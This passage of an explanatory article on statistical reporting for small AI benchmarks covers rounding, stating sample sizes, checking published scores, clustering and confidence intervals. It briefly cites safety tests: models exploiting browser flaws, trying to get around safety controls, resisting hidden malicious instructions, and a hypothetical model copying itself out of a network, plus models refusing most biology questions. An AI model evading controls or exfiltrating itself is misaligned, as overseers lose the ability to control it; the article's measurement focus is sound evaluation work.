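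Scientists disagree about that extra place, and the choice matters at n = 20. Cheng, Stephen and Yücel (2026), in *Practical guide to statistical reporting in optical imaging*, round a standard error to one significant digit but keep two if the first is a 1, because rounding 0.015 to 0.02 would change it a lot. They would keep Model A's standard error of 0.11 and print its score as 0.45, with the two decimals that steps of 0.05 require. *Theory of random measurement errors* calls the second digit of an uncertainty "the uncertainty of an uncertainty" and says authors should almost always drop it. That turns 0.11 into 0.1 and leaves one decimal for the score. Model A's 0.45 then becomes 0.5, the same as a model with ten passes, and Model B's 0.60 becomes 0.6, so a gap of three tasks looks like a gap of two.

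Clymo's basic rule would also shorten A's score to one decimal, but he has a separate rule for percentages. It is to use none with 10 or fewer observations, and to round to the nearest 5% with 11 to 20, the nearest 2% with 21 to 50 and the nearest 1% with 51 to 100. He prints 7 out of 17 as 40%, not 41%. Clymo presents this as a guard against overstated precision, but for up to 100 observations it also lets readers recover the count, because the rounding is never coarser than the percentage one observation represents (5% for 20 observations, 2% for 50 and 1% for 100). A reader who multiplies 40% by 17 gets 6.8, which rounds to 7. The drawback is that few readers will know the rule, and anyone who calculates 7/17 will think 40% is a mistake.

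Cole gives recommendations for each kind of statistic, based on both its uncertainty and what a reader needs to see.

| Statistic | Cole's recommendation | Invented example, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Whole number; one decimal allowed below 10%, and above 90% if the remainder matters | A 45%, B 60% |
| Difference between means | Enough decimals to show its standard error to one or two significant digits | 15 percentage points |
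| Standard error | One or two significant digits | 11 percentage points for A |
| Confidence interval | As for the score, perhaps with one digit fewer | Whole percentages |
| Ratio of two risks | Two significant digits if the first is 4 or more, otherwise three | B's pass rate is 1.33 times A's |

Cole recommends two or more decimals for percentages only when all the values being compared lie within 0.1 of a percentage point. He makes an exception for percentages above 90%, which is relevant to safety tests. A model that refuses 99.6% of harmful requests fails on 0.4%, and rounding the score to 100% would hide every failure. This can't happen on 20 tasks, because the highest score below 100% is 95%.

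Cole's recommendation for percentages depends on the size of the percentage, not on n, which leads to some odd results in small samples. A model that passes 1 of 20 tasks scores exactly 5%, but an author who uses the option of one decimal below 10% would print 5.0%. The added zero gives no more information than the final zero in 0.450. For differences, Cole's choice between one and two digits matters. The standard error of the gap between A and B is more than 10 points, so an author using two digits prints 15 points, while one using a single digit has to round to the nearest ten and print 20.

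Many publishers avoid these judgements by fixing the number of decimals. Cole reports that both the American Psychological Association and Cochrane told authors to use two. A fixed number keeps columns tidy, but the precision it gives depends on the unit. Cole found one paper that gave birth weight as 3465.31 grams and another that gave it as 3.05 kilograms. Both used two decimals, but the weight in grams has twice as many significant digits. Two decimals suit a score on 20 tasks when it is written as a share, such as 0.85, but the same score written as a percentage, 85%, needs none.

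Another common rule ties the number of decimals to the raw data. Neither the strict nor the looser version suits a pass-or-fail benchmark, because each 0 or 1 is an exact record, not a rounded measurement. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh argue for the strict version, that authors shouldn't report a mean more precisely than the original measurements, which makes sense for their example of blood tests that a laboratory reads to one decimal. Taken literally, it would turn A's 0.45 into 0 and B's 0.60 into 1. They mention that many researchers allow one decimal more than the raw data, which would give 0.5 and 0.6.

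The table below applies the main approaches to three invented results. The uncertainty column uses the rule from Cheng and colleagues.

| Invented result | By step | By uncertainty | Cole's percentages | Fixed at three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 tasks | 0.45 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.450 |
| 1 of 21 tasks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| 642 of 1,280 attempts at 20 tasks | 0.5016 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.502 |

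The conflict is sharpest in the last row. Extra attempts shrink the step quickly, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If the 20 tasks varied in difficulty as in Miller's illustration, the standard error after 64 attempts each would still be about 0.066, which is about 84 times the step. The last two digits of 0.5016 help a reader recover the 642 successes, but they don't help in judging how capable the model is.

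For 20 single attempts, the 0.05 step between possible scores is the better guide to how many decimal places to report. Dropping a digit is a poor way to express uncertainty. Rounding nine passes out of 20 to 0.5 makes it look as if the true rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but the 95% interval is about 40 percentage points wide. An author can report that interval and still give the exact count. For 1,280 attempts, "0.50" in the text and "642 of 1,280" in the table would serve both purposes better than any compromise over decimals.

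### What journals print

Barnett's study found that authors often don't follow such rules. He used a program to extract 43,119 percentages from 9,482 abstracts that 23 journals, mostly medical, published in 2017, and compared them with Cole's recommendations. About 55% had the recommended number of decimals, 12% had too few and 33% had too many, such as the 4214.53% in an abstract on vitamin E in cooked food. Only 21% of the abstracts used the recommended number of decimals for every percentage.

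Round numbers such as 10%, 50% and 75% are often thresholds or loose descriptions rather than results. When Barnett removed these, along with everything between 90% and 100%, the share with the right number of decimals fell to 50% and the share with too many rose to 40%. Before these removals, the share with the right number ranged from 53% in *JAMA* to 80% in *Lancet Planetary Health*, though the *Lancet Planetary Health* figure comes from only 30 percentages.

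These figures are a rough guide, because Barnett's program didn't extract sample sizes. The program required one decimal for any percentage between 0.1 and 10, so it marked "1 of 25 (4%)" as having too few, although 4% is exact. It would have accepted "4.0%", where the decimal adds nothing. Barnett thinks his results probably overstate the problem, since authors can have good reasons to depart from the recommendations. Only two of the 23 journals gave specific instructions about decimals, and both told authors not to use them for samples under 100. This is the most important rule for small benchmarks, but Barnett's program couldn't check it.

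### Rounding once, at the end

Both Cole, and Cheng and colleagues, say that authors should calculate at full precision and round only the reported result. Rounding twice can change the answer. If a model gets 15 of 33 questions right, its score is 0.4545..., which rounds to 0.45. An analyst who first stores the score as 0.455 and later rounds that to two decimals will report 0.46. Mistakes are also easy to make when rounding only once. In an example of rounding to one decimal, the guide by Cheng and colleagues turns 1.56 into 1.5 instead of 1.6.

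The safest way to find the difference between two models is to calculate it from the counts and round only the result. On the same 20 tasks, B's lead over A is (12 − 9)/20, or 0.15. For the two models with 21 tasks, it is (2 − 1)/21, which rounds to 0.048. If the benchmarks have different sizes, this means subtracting the unrounded shares. Rounding errors can add up when a calculation uses several rounded figures. The change in the gap between two models from one release to the next depends on four scores, so if each is rounded to a whole percentage, the change can be off by up to two percentage points.

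A difference calculated from unrounded results will sometimes disagree with the printed scores. For example, 2 of 21 and 1 of 21 are printed as 0.095 and 0.048, which differ by 0.047, but the unrounded difference rounds to 0.048. The author shouldn't alter a score to make the subtraction work. A note under the table can explain that the differences come from unrounded results, and printing "2 of 21" and "1 of 21" beside the scores lets readers check them.

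## Which sample sizes must be stated, and why?

A report should state how many tasks a benchmark contains, how many attempts the model made at each one, and how many results the evaluator left out. With these numbers, a reader can turn a percentage back into a count, calculate a margin of error, combine the score with others, and check whether the score is arithmetically possible.

Stating the size of each group of problems lets readers combine the groups' scores correctly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the 48 private problems in the older version of FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of those problems, so readers might wonder whether the model did better on them. It solved 25% of the 28, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept to itself. With the group sizes, readers can work out that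 the model solved 7 and 11 problems, or 18 of 48 (37.5%), which agrees with the published total. A simple average of 25% and 55% would have given 40%, because it ignores the difference in group size.

Some claims have no denominator. For example, an announcement that an AI system has solved an open mathematics problem doesn't show how many others it failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixed the denominator in advance by choosing 68 problems from a list of 652 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 3% (2 of 68).

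### Checking whether a score is possible

A reader can apply the GRIM test to a pass-or-fail benchmark by multiplying the score by n, taking the whole numbers on either side, dividing each by n, and rounding as the author did. If neither result matches the printed score, the score can't have come from one pass through n tasks. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 psychology articles, and several in 16 of them.

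OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) as 97.6%. The benchmark has 43 problems. Solving 42 of them would give 97.7% and solving 41 would give 95.3%, so no whole number of solved problems gives the reported score.

A failed test can have an innocent explanation. The author may have cut 42/43, which is 97.674...%, to 97.6% instead of rounding it to 97.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the previous version, similarly gives 8 of 48 as 16%, although 16.67% rounds to 17%. The score could also be an average over several runs, but it would take at least 19 runs of 43 problems to produce 97.6%.

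The most likely explanation is that n is 41, not 43, because Epoch AI normally scores models on only the 41 private problems. A model that solves 40 of 41 scores 97.56%, which rounds to 97.6%. The other scores in the same row of OpenAI's table mostly support this.

| Model | Printed score | Nearest count out of 43 | Nearest count out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 42 (97.7%) | 40 (97.6%) |
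| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 38 (88.4%) | 36 (87.8%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 36 (83.7%) | 34 (82.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 31 (72.1%) | 30 (73.2%) |

Only about 1 in 24 one-decimal percentages are possible scores on 41 problems, so three matches among four different scores are unlikely to be a coincidence. If digits were cut off instead of rounded, 97.6% could be a score on 43 problems, but 87.8% and 73.2% still could not.

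The 83.0% is still unexplained, because no single run on fewer than 47 problems can produce it. Someone may have rounded 34 of 41 to 83% and later added a zero to match the rest of the column, or the figure may be an average over 20 or more runs. A printed count would show how the figure was calculated.

OpenAI also gives Astra's score as 98% in the opening paragraph of the announcement, which fits both 40 of 41 and 42 of 43. A whole percentage is normally precise enough for a benchmark of this size, but here the extra decimal showed that the obvious n was wrong.

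Counts also make it easier to see how much two sources disagree. 量子位's article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on the same benchmark, while OpenAI reports 87.8%. On 41 problems, that is a difference of one correct answer, 37 versus 36. The article also reports Epoch AI's claim that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem, although Astra scored 97.6%. It explains that the claim combines successes from different models on different dates. Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before, but it didn't solve every problem in one run.

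The same check gives more information about a safety benchmark of exactly 20 tasks. OpenAI measured how often a model could use each of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to run its own code. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. With one attempt at each task, only multiples of 5% are possible, so the models must have made several attempts at each flaw or earned partial credit. Ten attempts per flaw is the smallest number that would explain both scores, as 78 and 11 successes out of 200. OpenAI's footnote gives the number of flaws but not the number of attempts.

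A score of zero doesn't show how many trials were run. On an internal test of whether models try to get around safety controls, OpenAI reports 0.00% for Astra and 0.29% for Sol. Sol's figure requires at least 339 pass-or-fail trials, so the test was probably fairly large. If OpenAI had tested only Astra, a reader couldn't have known whether the score meant 0 of 20 trials or 0 of 20,000.

### One person in a trial of 153

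In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). According to the abstract, 5.2% of the AI group did so, against 6.6% of the internet-only group.

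The results section gives the counts: 4 of 77 people finished in the AI group and 5 of 76 in the other group, a difference of one person. Without these counts, a reader could mistake the AI group's completion rate, 21% lower in relative terms, for evidence that AI gets in the way. One more success would have raised the AI group's rate to 6.5%, about the same as the other group's, and two more would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI cuts the completion rate to about a quarter or that it more than doubles it.

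A careful reader could have worked out the counts from the abstract, which gives the total of 153. With two groups of about 76 people, rates of 5.2% and 6.6% correspond to four and five successes. But few readers will do that arithmetic, and "4 of 77" is hardly longer than "5.2%".

The counts also show why Hong and colleagues needed other measures. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. When the researchers tracked how far people got through each procedure, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

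### What n can count

In the biology trial, n is the number of participants. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, so counting attempts would have given a larger n and measured something different. AI evaluations have even more quantities that could be reported as n.

| What n counts | Example | What the number helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 41 private Tier 4 problems | How well the score represents a wider skill |
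| Attempts per task | METR's six | How much luck in the model's answers affects the score |
| Runs | GPT-5 Pro's two passes through Tier 4 | Whether the score is typical, an average or the best of several |
| Independent groups of tasks | 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages | How many separate tests of skill the benchmark contains |
| Graders | Outside experts marking bioweapons answers | How much the score depends on one person's judgement |
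| Human participants | 76 people without AI in the biology trial | How precise the human comparison is |

A report can state one of these numbers correctly and still mislead readers who take it for another. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs on the older Tier 4, but Epoch AI also gives a combined figure of 17%, which counts problems solved in at least one run. The combined figure will usually rise with more runs, even if the model doesn't improve.

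The gap between the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once can be much wider. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, describes ten simulated multi-step attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying might care more about the nine successes, while someone asking how reliable the model is would want the 59%. Both need to know how many attempts Astra had at each attack, because succeeding on nine of ten within two attempts each would be more alarming than within fifty.

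Irregular is clearer about another test, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. For the difficulty levels within that test, its text gives only percentages. Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones. It might have scored higher on the hard ones because the labels don't match what is difficult for AI, or because one level has only a few challenges. Readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

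In one part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), n is the number of attempts an attacker gets, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. This is much harder than resisting a single attempt. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in outside content, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, averaged per query. If every query had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 queries would get through at least once about 19% of the time.

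The number of runs matters most when a developer reports only the best one. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the best across effort settings, which control how long the model thinks. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, and its developer runs it once at each of four settings that make no difference to that chance. A single run would average nine passes, but the best of the four would average 11.3, or 56%. The developer should state how many settings it tried and give the result for each.

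A report should also give the number of graders and how many of them marked each answer. If one strict person marks every answer, adding tasks won't average out the strictness. For a human baseline, the report should give the number of people as well as the number of tasks. A score of 45% could come from one expert who tried 20 tasks or from 20 experts who tried one each, and the first would mostly reflect that expert's ability.

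STREAM, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report the number of test items and the number of runs. Readers need both because the two numbers affect the margin of error differently.

### Why more attempts don't replace more tasks

With n tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

variance of the score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × m)

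Extra attempts at each task reduce the variance that comes from the model's answers (within-task), but not the variance that comes from the choice of tasks (between-task). The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two terms.

In the extreme case, a model always passes 10 of 20 tasks and never passes the other 10. Its chance of passing each task is either 1 or 0, which is 0.5 away from the average, so the between-task variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The within-task variance is zero, so the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, however many times the model repeats the tasks.

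If the model makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks and an analyst treats them as 100 independent results, the analyst will get a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 0.05. This is less than half the correct figure, because the 80 repeat attempts added no information.

If the model had a 50% chance of passing every task, the analyst would be right, because all the variance would lie within tasks and 100 attempts would be as informative as 100 tasks. Real benchmarks fall in between, as in Miller's illustration, where the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The table gives the standard error in each case for 20 tasks and an average score of 50%.

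| Attempts per task | Every task a coin flip | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Half always passed, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

An analyst who treated all attempts as independent would get the coin-flip column's figures in every case. With 64 attempts per task, the evaluation would then look about eight times as precise as it is in the case shown in the last column.

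An analyst can calculate the standard error without knowing which column applies. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task, which leaves 20 numbers, and then calculating the standard error from the spread of those 20. The result automatically includes both kinds of variance. This method requires the results for each task, so a reader who has only the overall score can't use it.

If Astra made ten attempts at each of the 20 browser flaws, the standard error of its 39.0% score could be anywhere from about 3 to almost 11 percentage points. The range is so wide because the 78 successes could come from about eight flaws that Astra nearly always exploited or from all 20 flaws, each exploited about 40% of the time.

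The formula needs the between-task term only if the tasks represent a wider skill. If a company only wants to know whether a model can break into its own 20 servers, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. A model that always gets into the same ten has a known success rate of 50%. Most safety evaluations are used to support broader claims, so they need the term.

### Groups of related tasks

Tasks can overlap just as attempts do. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably struggle with it in German too. Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage, hacking tests may include several challenges based on the same kind of flaw, and METR has families of similar tasks.

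Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller uses a clustered standard error, which adds a correction to the ordinary one:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + S / n²)

S is a sum over all pairs of tasks in the same cluster. Each pair adds twice the product of the two tasks' scores, after subtracting the overall average from each score. If related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If tasks in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel out.

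Suppose the 20 tasks in the invented example were ten pairs, and model B passed both tasks in six pairs and failed both in four. Its average score is 0.60, so each passed task is 0.4 above the average and each failed task is 0.6 below. Each passed pair adds 2 × 0.4², or 0.32, to S, and each failed pair adds 2 × 0.6², or 0.72, for a total of 4.8. Dividing this by 20² gives 0.012. Adding that to the square of the ordinary standard error, which is also 0.012, doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.15. Ten independent tasks would have given the same standard error, because the second task in each pair added no information.

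The correction can be large on real benchmarks. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM. The DROP questions therefore gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

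On a benchmark of 20 tasks, the correction for clustering is rough because it depends on so few clusters. A developer can still easily list which tasks belong together, so that readers can see whether the benchmark contains 20 separate tests of skill or five.

Results from the same person can form a cluster too. Each participant in the biology trial worked on up to five tasks, and someone who is good at one is likely to be good at others. Hong and colleagues allowed for this in an analysis, added after the trial, that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Treating each result as coming from a different person would have made the estimate look more certain.

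### When the denominator changes

Evaluators often finish with fewer usable results than they planned. A model may refuse a task, or the connection to it may fail halfway through. How the evaluator handles these cases can change the score more than rounding can. Suppose that, in the invented example, three of model A's 11 failures were refusals and two were crashed attempts.

| Invented example: A passes 9 tasks, refuses 3, crashes on 2 and fails 6 | Calculation | Score |
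|---|---|---|
| Refusals and crashes count as failures | 9/20 | 45% |
| Crashes left out | 9/18 | 50% |
| Refusals and crashes left out | 9/15 | 60% |

A's score in the last row equals B's 12 of 20, but the two scores now cover different tasks. A fair comparison would leave out the same five tasks for B, and the result would depend on which five they were. B would have 8 of 15 (53%) and fall behind A if it had passed four of them, but would have 12 of 15 (80%) if it had failed all five. Reporting "9 of 20 tasks (45%), one attempt each, with 3 refusals and 2 crashes counted as failures" would let readers calculate A's other scores. To compare the models fairly, they would also need the list of affected tasks.

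How to count refusals depends on what the test is for. A refusal is a good result when testing whether a model will help a criminal, but it shows very little about whether the model has a dangerous skill, and counting it as a failure there makes the model look less capable than it may be. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. On a health benchmark, it replaced Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from Claude Opus 5, so the score is for the two models combined. OpenAI disclosed both choices in footnotes but didn't state how many answers it replaced, so readers can't tell how much of the health score came from Opus 5.

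Epoch AI's page for the older FrontierMath shows how to disclose technical failures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, or 9 of 48, after Epoch AI marked three problems as incorrect because at least ten retries had failed. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, with errors affecting eight of the 48. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. The true effect was probably much smaller, since few models of the time solved many of these problems, but readers can judge that because Epoch AI published the counts.

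Epoch AI later decided to accept runs in which up to 2% of the tasks fail for technical reasons, noting that the effect is usually well within the standard error. This allows five failures on the 290 problems in the easier tiers but none on 48 problems, where a single failure is 2.1%. A percentage tolerance is therefore strictest on the smallest benchmarks, where each lost task affects the score most.

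Limits on time or length can also cause unfinished attempts to be counted as failures. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the browser flaws as an artifact of a 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. A report should therefore state how many attempts a limit cut short.

Running only part of a benchmark is reasonable if the evaluator chooses the problems at random. Epoch AI drew a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems for DeepSeek-V3.2 because the service it used to run the model failed so often, and it retried each problem until it finished. Using about a third of the problems makes the standard error roughly 1.7 times as large, but random selection doesn't favor easy or hard problems. Scoring only the problems that happened to finish could have favored easy ones, since hard problems tend to take longer and the connection is more likely to fail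 during a longer run.

Scores on the same benchmark are also hard to compare when they come from different subsets. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's early FrontierMath results used 180 problems while Epoch AI's own used 290, and lists this as one possible reason the results differed.

Removing a broken task improves a benchmark but changes what its scores mean. According to 量子位, Epoch AI began its 2026 review of FrontierMath after OpenAI found more errors than expected. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag doubtful problems, which mathematicians then checked. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so Astra's 97.6% and the best score at the July 2025 launch, about 5%, come from different sets of problems. These changes can't explain most of the rise. Even if the old version had marked Astra wrong on all 19 affected problems, Astra would still have solved at least 28 of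 48, or 58%. Readers can calculate this only because Epoch AI published how many problems it corrected and removed.

In human trials, participants who leave early create the same problem as crashed runs. Of the 153 participants in the biology trial, 25 left or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them in the main analysis as not completing the workflow, and also analysed the remaining 128 separately.

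For growing cells, the choice of which participants to count changed whether the result was statistically significant. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Among those who attended enough sessions, 51 of 64 and 40 of 64 succeeded, and the p-value fell to 0.025. The full analysis is safer because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, and people who give up may differ from those who stay. A paper that printed only the percentages for those who attended enough sessions, 79.7% and 62.5%, would have reported a significant benefit without showing that it depended on leaving out 25 people.

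## How uncertain is a score from twenty tasks?

Model A in the invented example passes 9 of 20 tasks, so its true pass rate could plausibly be between about a quarter and about two thirds. The common statistical methods give fairly similar ranges for this score, but their ranges differ much more when a model passes nearly every task or almost none. Developers hope for a result near one of these extremes when they test for something the model should never do.

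### Four ways to calculate an interval

The simplest method is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results varies roughly along a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If s is the observed score and n is the number of tasks, the interval is:

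s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For model A, the 95% confidence interval is 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.111, or 0.23 to 0.67. The formula estimates the standard error from the observed score because the true share is unknown. A model that scores close to 1 by luck therefore gets a standard error that is too small as well as a score that is too high.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by working backwards. For each possible true share p, it uses the standard error that p would produce, and it keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If A's true share were 0.26, the standard error would be 0.098, and a score of 0.45 would be 1.94 standard errors away, so 0.26 is just inside the interval. If the true share were 0.70, the score would be 2.4 standard errors away, so 0.70 is outside. Solving for the two limits gives a quadratic equation, whose solution, with z = 1.96, is:

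(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For model A, the limits are 0.26 and 0.66. The centre of the interval is 0.458 instead of 0.45 because the formula shifts it towards one half, as if the model had made about four more attempts and passed two of them.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each number of passes instead of a bell curve. For nine passes in twenty tasks, the lower limit is the true share at which a model would pass nine or more tasks only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which it would pass nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This gives 0.23 to 0.68. If the tasks are independent, the method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the coverage is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

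A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of the true share was before the test. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, after k passes in n tasks, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The middle 95% of that distribution for model A runs from 0.26 to 0.66. If the prior is reasonable, there is a 95% probability that the true share is in this range.

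The table compares the four methods on model A's result and two more extreme ones.

| Invented result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 0.23 to 0.67 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 0.26 to 0.66 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.999 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.17 | 0.001 to 0.16 |

For 19 of 20, the normal interval includes shares above 1, which are impossible. Even if it were cut off at 1, its lower limit of 0.85 would still be too high. For 0 of 20, the interval has no width, as if 20 failures proved that the model can never succeed. On a 20-task benchmark, the normal interval has one of these two problems for 8 of the 21 possible scores. It extends outside the possible range for scores of 1, 2, 3, 17, 18 and 19, and has no width for 0 and 20.

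Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from the LangChain tool-use test. In its 20 questions, a model has to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, each of which types one letter. Among the six models in their main chart, the normal intervals for GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B had zero width or extended below 0 or above 1. The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals stayed between 0 and 1.

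Larger samples can have the same problem. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in text written by language models, gives the example of a 100% failure rate in 180 tests. The normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, and the Wilson interval from 97.9% to 100%.

### What "never observed in 20 tasks" means

The upper limit after zero successes has a simple derivation. If a model has a probability p of misbehaving on each task, independently, its chance of getting through n tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

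(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 20 tasks, the rule gives 15%, while the exact solution is 13.9%.

The Clopper-Pearson limit of 17% is higher than the rule of three's because it leaves 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts all 5% on one side. For zero successes, the Wilson formula simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84). *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, reports a Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for 0 of 65 responses, where the rule of three gives 4.6%. Each limit is correct by its own definition, so a report should name its method.

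The rule also gives the number of tasks an evaluator needs. Showing that a behaviour occurs on fewer than 1% of tasks requires about 300 tasks with no occurrences, and showing that it occurs on fewer than 0.1% requires about 3,000. Twenty tasks can reliably detect only common behaviours.

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance of never seeing it in 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 1 in 7 | 5% |
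| 1 in 20 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks would almost certainly pass a test of twenty tasks. If people then gave it a million similar tasks, it would misbehave about 1,000 times. That rate may be tolerable if the misbehavior is a rude answer, but probably not if it is an attempt to copy itself out of a company's network.

Finding no misbehaviour in 20 tasks can still be good evidence that a model has changed. If the previous version misbehaved on half of such tasks, an unchanged model would have about a one in a million chance of behaving well on all 20. How the evaluator chose the tasks also matters. If experts wrote all 20 to provoke the behaviour, the rate in ordinary use may be far below 14%, but the formula doesn't estimate how far.

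One genuine success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it at least sometimes, but zero successes don't prove that it can't. Repeating the same 20 tasks 50 times doesn't make up for having so few tasks. The 1,000 attempts aren't independent, so an evaluator can't divide three by 1,000 to get an upper bound on the success rate.

The Bayesian interval in the table above starts at 0.001 because it covers the middle 95% of the curve, which leaves out the lowest 2.5% as well as the highest. After 20 clean results, it would exclude a true rate of one in 1,000, although the data give no evidence against a rate that low. An interval covering the most plausible 95% runs from 0 to 0.13, which is more sensible. The uniform prior is also a strange choice for rare behaviours. It implies an expected rate of 50% before the test and 4.5% after 20 clean results, and someone with good reason to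 expect a much lower rate would not accept either figure.

### How often the intervals are right

The best test of an interval method is its coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. Researchers can measure coverage in simulations, where they set the true value themselves.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals for each set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. In small samples, the normal intervals contained it much less often than their stated confidence levels. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated levels at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more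 often than stated. All the methods improved with more questions.

This simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates concentrated around one half, five sixths and one sixth. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide in the smallest samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly with more data.

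Average coverage over all true rates can be good even when coverage at some of them is poor. For 20 independent tasks, the exact coverage at a given true rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the scores whose intervals contain that rate.

| True share | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
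| 0.95 | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 18% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

The four methods perform equally well when the true share is 0.5. A model passes all 20 tasks 36% of the time when the true share is 0.95, and 82% of the time when it is 0.99. Whenever it passes all 20, the normal interval shrinks to a single wrong value, 100%. The Bayesian column has poor coverage at 0.99 because it uses the middle 95% of the curve.

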